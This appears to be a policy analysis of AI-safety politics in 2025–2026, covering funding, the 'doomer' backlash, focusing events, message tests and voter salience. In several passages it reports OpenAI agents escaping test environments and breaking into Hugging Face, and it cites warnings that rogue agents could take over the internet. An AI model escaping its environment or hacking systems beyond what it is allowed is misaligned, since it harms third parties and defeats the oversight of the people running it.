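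Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funds Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant and that the next wave of such funding, $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies going public. So an investigator, an advocate and a congressional adviser may all rely on one donor, whose future budget rises with the value of the companies they scrutinise.

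A donor who profits from AI shares has a reason to want the industry to grow, which weakens the theory of a plot to halt AI. The source of the funding also doesn't change what happened at Hugging Face. The critics of AI companies don't act as one body either, and the Center for AI Safety has attacked Anthropic. The other side also has funding, including from the super PAC Leading the Future.

Outside money in congressional offices doesn't come only from doomers either. In December 2023 *Politico* reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Congress pays for little technical expertise of its own, so outside donors pay for it. The complaint justifies disclosing clearly who funds each fellow, whichever side the donor is on.

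The administration has concentrated on this objection since the summer of 2026, though warnings can be coordinated and still be true. Critics quoted by Fortune call the administration's attacks on effective altruism a distraction from growing public concern (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

### Did the backlash change any decisions?

Few decisions can be attributed to the backlash, because in most cases the decision came first or officials had another sufficient reason for it.

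| Decision | Sign of the backlash | Other reason |
|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047 (September 2024) | Accelerationist investors campaigned against the bill | Governor Newsom objected to rules based on a model's size and cost |
| Repeal of Biden's order (January 2025) | Republicans blamed it for holding back innovation | They also wanted to remove its "left-wing ideas" |
| US institute loses "safety" from its name (June 2025) | Vance had mocked the word in Paris | The commerce secretary complained of censorship and regulation |
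| Order against state AI laws (December 2025) | Sacks had blamed Anthropic for those laws in October | Republicans had been trying to block them since the spring |
| Removal of the testing centre's new director (April 2026) | The director had worked at Anthropic | The government was in a dispute with the company |
| Shorter review of new models (June 2026) | Sacks objected to the first draft | Companies said three months was too long |

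The clearest case involves staffing. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, started work as director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on a Monday in April 2026 and was out of the job by Thursday. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes the removal to Burns's ties to Anthropic, and Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report, based on anonymous sources, that gives the same reason. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to go in another direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

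Even here, the officials may have been objecting to the company rather than to a belief about catastrophe. Anthropic was then contesting the Defense Department's attempt to cut it off from military suppliers, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes. Officials might therefore have opposed giving the post to a former Anthropic employee whatever they thought about catastrophic risk.

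Hostility to Anthropic also sometimes led to tighter control of AI. In June 2026 the administration, which had dismissed doomers, imposed export controls that led the company to take its newest models offline. This was a more forceful intervention against a model than any Biden had made. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House had learned that an entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model at hacking. One source familiar with the administration's thinking also complained that Anthropic had failed to appreciate "the ideological differences".

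Some advocates have moved away from the language of extinction, though ridicule may not be the reason. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, found that messages about extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. They blame people's reluctance to think about death and their difficulty imagining exponential growth. They report that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

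### Cause or cover

Officials can also use a label as cover for a decision they made for other reasons. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) makes this case against Sacks, whom it describes as an investor with extensive AI holdings who steered policy to the industry's benefit. His investments gave him a motive, but they don't establish what he believed.

In August 2025 Sacks objected that the forecasts had failed, but conceded that things could change. They did change, and by September 2026 the objection had become that somebody had "orchestrated" the alarm. If the forecasts had been the main reason for opposing rules, new evidence should have weakened the opposition. The change of objection fits an opposition that rested on something else, such as the race with China, but it also fits a sincere belief that a rival company was manipulating the public.

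The reported reason for the shorter review period was competition. Basu writes that Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was an eternity in frontier AI and could slow American companies while China raced ahead, an argument they could have made without the word "doomer".

### The same label in 2026

The "doomer" label was probably not enough to cause the retreat of 2025, since it didn't block the return of 2026, when Trump himself was using it. The accord of 29 September covered models that hack into systems in unintended ways, and in October the Super Intelligence Force commissioned its report on AI risk (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The label hadn't stopped policy earlier either, as Britain and South Korea persuaded 16 AI companies to make safety commitments at Seoul six months after the manifesto and the OpenAI crisis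 of late 2023. The label also can't explain the silence before 2023, when hardly anyone used it about AI, or the change of subject in Paris, which France had begun before the label had any influence in Washington.

The comparison is imperfect because Sacks, the label's main user, had changed jobs. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes how, after he left, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, worried about what Mythos could do to banks. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, listened and helped to reopen contact with Anthropic. Sacks's influence from inside may therefore have mattered in 2025, though in May 2026 he could still phone the president and get the order weakened.

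The backlash may also have kept the new measures voluntary. According to Gold (2026), *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, the administration's usual defence in September was that the leading companies could police themselves. The accord asked them to do roughly that. Competition with China would also explain this outcome, so we can't separate the two causes from the American record alone.

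The backlash could still set the framing back gradually. Basu reports that people inside AI companies fear warnings about catastrophe will come to be seen as opposition to Trump, which would make it politically risky for Republicans to repeat them. That has not fully happened, since some Republicans in Congress have backed the SAFE AI Act or a kill switch.

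## Were governments waiting for an incident, or for voters?

Ridicule of "doomers" was loudest in September 2026, the month the White House reached its safety accord, so something else was pushing officials to act. Two common explanations fit the evidence poorly. One is that governments deal with rare dangers only after something goes wrong in public. AI agents did break out of their tests that summer, but President Trump had signed his testing order in June, before those incidents. The other is that politicians act when enough voters insist, but message tests in the United States and Britain found that extinction was the AI danger least likely to move people to action.

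### How disasters make law

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that pushes a problem up the political agenda. John Kingdon, who developed the idea of policy windows, counted crises, disasters and powerful symbols as focusing events. But he thought an event seldom had this effect unless it confirmed a worry that officials already held or came with others like it.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the 1990s, defined a focusing event more strictly, as one that is sudden and uncommon. It does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. Officials and the public learn of it at about the same time. Birkland found that earthquakes changed American policy more than hurricanes did, largely because engineers and scientists had organised around earthquakes and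 had proposals ready.

American drug law shows the pattern. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe. Thalidomide later caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, though an American reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the market in the United States. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to regulate the drug industry had stalled, but when Americans learned of the scandal in 1962, Congress revived it and passed a version within months. Its best-known clause made companies prove that their drugs worked, although thalidomide's problem was that it was dangerous. The scandal got the law passed, but much of the content came from the earlier bill.

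The nuclear precedent is closer to AI because it involved no victims. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, which showed that civilian exports could lead to a bomb. The main exporting countries began meeting in London the following year and published common export rules in 1978.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

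In 1937 newspapers and officials learned of the deaths at the same time, but an AI company usually learns of an incident first and often decides when and how much to disclose. Officials therefore start with the company's account.

Political pressure also depends on who is harmed. Most voters have never used Hugging Face. If the same agents had shut down a hospital's computers, politicians would presumably have faced much more pressure.

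The causes of AI incidents are also harder to establish. Chemists could identify the solvent in the 1937 medicine, and that settled what the law should prevent. When an AI agent breaks out of a test, one expert may blame a badly built test environment, while another blames the model for pursuing its goal by any available means. Officials who agree that the incident was serious can still disagree about whether to require more secure test environments or limits on the model.

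A government also cannot always recall the product. In 1937 inspectors recovered most of the 240 gallons of medicine the manufacturer had made, but nobody could collect every copy of an open-weight model that thousands of people had downloaded.

Finally, drug law improved because people survived each disaster and could learn from it. Nobody would be left to learn from human extinction, so it can never serve as a focusing event. Governments would have to infer the risk from smaller incidents, and sceptics can reasonably dispute that inference.

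Even a disaster that everyone notices may change little. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet by the summer of 2026 Congress had not required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, a precaution the industry supports.

### Which came first in 2026?

The table sets the year's main events beside the government acts that came with or soon after them. The last column gives the best reason to doubt that the event caused the act.

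| Event in 2026 | Government acts | Sign that the act was already under way |
|---|---|---|
| April: Anthropic previews Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills | Trump's order on voluntary testing (2 June); export controls on Anthropic's newest models (June) | The 2025 AI Action Plan already called for tests of hacking ability |
| July: OpenAI agents leave a test environment and break into Hugging Face | Two bills in the House (23 July); the EU's first formal requests to developers (24 August) | A House draft with audits and incident reports dates from 2 June; the EU's powers began on a date that the AI Act had fixed |
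| Early to mid-September: an Anthropic researcher resigns with a warning, and company leaders call for a slower pace | A UN Security Council meeting and a bill to ban superintelligence (23 September); the White House accord (29 September) | Senator Bernie Sanders announced the bill before the company leaders spoke |
| 19–20 September: OpenAI agents escape a test environment again | The accord; a special meeting of the EU's scientific panel (9 October); Britain's proposed power to inspect AI firms (October) | The European Commission had warned developers on 11 September |

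The first row is the clearest case of a government acting without needing an accident. Trump's order was in draft about two months before the Hugging Face break-in, but he cancelled the signing on 21 May. He told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The article links the order to Claude Mythos Preview, which can find complicated software flaws and write the steps for exploiting them. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of flaws.

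The order's focus on hacking and the Treasury secretary's alarm about Mythos both support the link. Mythos meets only part of Birkland's definition, since it showed that greater harm was possible but had injured nobody, and Anthropic chose when to preview it. That makes it more like India's test than the poisoned medicine.

The 2023 window also opened after a demonstration, the release of ChatGPT, rather than a disaster. Both sharp rises in official attention therefore followed a new AI ability that ministers could see for themselves or have explained to them.

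But a demonstration doesn't determine which policy follows. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost, and Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. Officials took it as a reason to go faster. The Mythos preview led to testing partly because security agencies already knew how to handle hacking and had testing ready as a remedy.

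The incidents of July and September seem to have affected what governments addressed more than when they acted. The June order dealt only with human attackers, while the September accord also covered models that break into systems on their own. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. The second escape came only nine or ten days before the accord, which made loss of control hard to leave out.

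### Did other capitals react at the same time?

Europe reacted later than Washington and to different events. The Commission's first formal requests in August followed a timetable, but its September warning to developers and its October investigation responded directly to the summer's incidents. In Britain, regulation returned to the government's agenda only after the summer. The dates suggest that Mythos mattered most in Washington, where security agencies led the response, and that the escapes mattered more in Brussels and London.

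The Security Council meeting on 23 September shows how little the same facts settled. France convened it, and the speakers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report, records the responses:

- Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the executives were right that they could not prevent a disaster alone. He promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.
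- France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and called for international regulation.
- Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to create a "new global governance structure".
- China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forcing countries to take sides and urged them to promote open-source models.

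Other speakers at the UN that week worried more about weapons that choose their own targets. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine told the General Assembly that AI might soon start deciding what happens on the battlefield. Calls to control AI were therefore about at least two dangers, which had different remedies.

The UN already had places to continue the discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly had set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*), though neither can order a company to do anything. After the week's speeches, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, welcoming the calls for pacing but saying that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

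A focusing event can explain why so many governments discussed loss of control in the same month, but not why they reached opposite conclusions. Those conclusions fit the positions they already held.

### The company leaders' September

In early September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and posted that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ahmed reports that the post had 175 million views, counting repeat views, and that Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, agreed and put the risk above 10 per cent.

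On Saturday 12 September, the heads of rival companies endorsed a slowdown within nine hours of one another. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the order of events:

1. At 10 a.m. in Washington, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies must pace the most advanced work until safety catches up. He warned that rogue agents might take over the whole internet in as little as six months.
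2. An hour later Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". He had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.
3. At 12.30 p.m. Altman agreed too. In an interview released that day, he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.
4. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct, although the details needed work.

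The statements were a change of position. Stokel-Walker notes that company leaders had usually asked governments to act quickly on AI without slowing it down. But Amodei was already impatient with governments before the break-in. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from before July, he had likened political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

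Amodei also said that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies led China's, because a longer delay would let Chinese projects overtake them. Trump put that lead at about a year, which would limit a slowdown to about a year. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, responded that night by challenging Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves or admit that they wanted regulatory capture.

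The executives probably believed what they said and were also trying to get ahead of the politicians. Berkowitz points out that the midterm elections were 51 days away, and that legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to keep it in session to deal with AI. A voluntary slowdown could spare the companies a harsher law written by someone else. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports similar views from experts and former government evaluators, who told the Associated Press that the two companies seemed to want public favour and the right to set the terms of their own safety rules.

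The accord that followed 17 days later adopted part of what the leaders had asked for. Amodei's essay had called for outside evaluators based inside the companies, and the accord promised outside auditors but contained no slowdown. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives the accord's formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and concludes that the United States will continue to rely on self-regulation. At the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

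On the day the executives addressed the Security Council, Sanders and his allies unveiled a harsher alternative. Their bill would ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

### What the message tests found

If politicians were responding to voters that September, it matters which dangers voters care about. In two recent experiments on this question, extinction came last.

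*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each of the 15 questions showed respondents four messages chosen at random and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times on average, alongside different messages. Because respondents had to choose between messages, they could not call everything important.

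Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Messages about weapons did modestly well, especially among Trump voters and older people. Existential risk had the lowest score overall, and most groups ranked it last or second to last, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this partly to people's lack of personal reference points for an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through. They contrast this with the response to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that changed opinion. Its viewers knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

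The test was a forced choice with no control group, so it could only rank messages against one another. A message could come last and still be persuasive, so the result doesn't show that people don't care about extinction. Weapons are also a catastrophic risk, so the theme that did poorly was extinction, not catastrophe in general. American officials made a similar distinction, keeping weapons and hacking on their lists of risks through 2025 but dropping loss of control.

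The second experiment is stronger because it compared randomly assigned groups. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran it in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. According to the lab's own account, *The data center fight is going global* (Waging Nonviolence, 2026), the experiment tested 11 arguments, including environmental damage, lost jobs, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction by a superintelligent AI. The lab registered its plan in advance and measured how willing people were to act.

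| Argument | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The strongest argument scored exactly 100, so the scale is presumably relative. A score of 14 means that the extinction argument did far less than the environmental one to make people want to act, not that 14 per cent of readers were persuadable.

The trial also recorded behaviour, and more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The research aimed to find out how to get people to act. The lab director's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it. It also identifies the main weakness of such experiments, that a message that works in a survey may fail in a real campaign.

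The tests are limited evidence about policy for two reasons. Both teams studied how to recruit campaigners, who are much rarer and more active than worried voters. Both tests also came before the Mythos preview and the summer's escapes. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. If so, the events of 2026 may have made loss of control a better message than when they tested it, but neither experiment can show whether they did.

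### Wide support, low priority

Polls on AI rules gave very different results from the message tests. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security, even if they slowed development. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults in 2026, found that the public overwhelmingly favours more active regulation and that AI increasingly affects how people vote. Yet respondents to a June 2025 survey by Trippenbach's organisation, which covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries, ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

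These findings are compatible because they concern different things. A poll on AI rules measures which side people take, but not salience, the political science term for how much an issue matters to people compared with others. Salience decides whether an issue affects their vote. Even a questionnaire that makes people choose carefully can fail to measure it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, for example, respondents compare pairs of proposals that differ in whether they aim at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies write them, and whether they apply nationally or internationally. Someone can have a firm preference in every pair and still not think about AI when voting.

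Politicians may ignore a large majority on an issue when the minority is more likely to change its vote over it. In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 80,000 want strict AI rules, but only one in 100 of them would change their vote over the issue. The other 20,000 oppose the rules, perhaps because they hope for jobs at a new data centre, and one in 20 of them would switch. A candidate who backs the rules would gain 800 votes and lose 1,000, a net loss of 200.

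If the share of supporters who would switch their vote rises from one in 100 to two in 100, they bring the candidate 1,600 votes, for a net gain of 600. An incident can cause this increase without changing anyone's opinion of the rules, which is why a focusing event and public pressure are hard to separate.

Data centres are a highly salient issue. In a poll cited by Waging Nonviolence, 71 per cent of Americans opposed living near one, 48 per cent of them strongly, compared with 53 per cent who opposed living near a nuclear power plant. People gave water, energy, noise and the lack of local consent as reasons. The campaign on extinction is much smaller. PauseAI, which wants to halt the most advanced AI development, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London at the end of February 2026. Part of the support came from a group organising protests against data centres the same weekend,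 according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

A child's death has also moved the public more than any warning from an AI lab. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, and rose only in late August 2025, after news that a teenager had killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot. The story met most of Birkland's conditions because it had an identifiable victim and a family who could speak to reporters. Public attention led California to pass a law within weeks, but on companion chatbots, not catastrophic risk.

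### How alarm among officials can be enough

Governments have often acted on catastrophic risk without this pressure. When few voters follow an issue, officials, experts and organised interests decide it among themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues expected this to favour the industry, since the technology companies had the lobbyists and the Trump administration's sympathy, and in 2025 it did. But in 2026 the Treasury secretary, the security agencies and other powerful people became alarmed, and they got a testing order without a protest or a petition.

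The Bletchley summit had worked the same way. Prime Minister Sunak could call it, invite 28 countries and found an institute without a vote in Parliament or a popular movement. Persuading legislators can also take few people. ControlAI, a British campaign group with about three full-time staff, got more than 100 parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures. But Britain still has no law on frontier AI. A declaration or an institute needs the agreement of only a few people at the top, while a law that binds rich companies has to get through months of lobbying, and voters can't help it pass if they don't notice it.

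Low salience also helps explain why American policy was so unstable. Biden's reporting rule had the backing of a few officials, so it was easy to remove. Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office, and there was no sign that this lost him support.

By contrast, the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a freeze on state AI laws. Senators had many reasons, including states' rights. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican and one of the most prominent opponents, objected that the freeze would weaken protections for children online. Few senators were defending laws against AI catastrophe, because no state had yet enacted one. Less than three months later, California Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which the freeze would probably have blocked.
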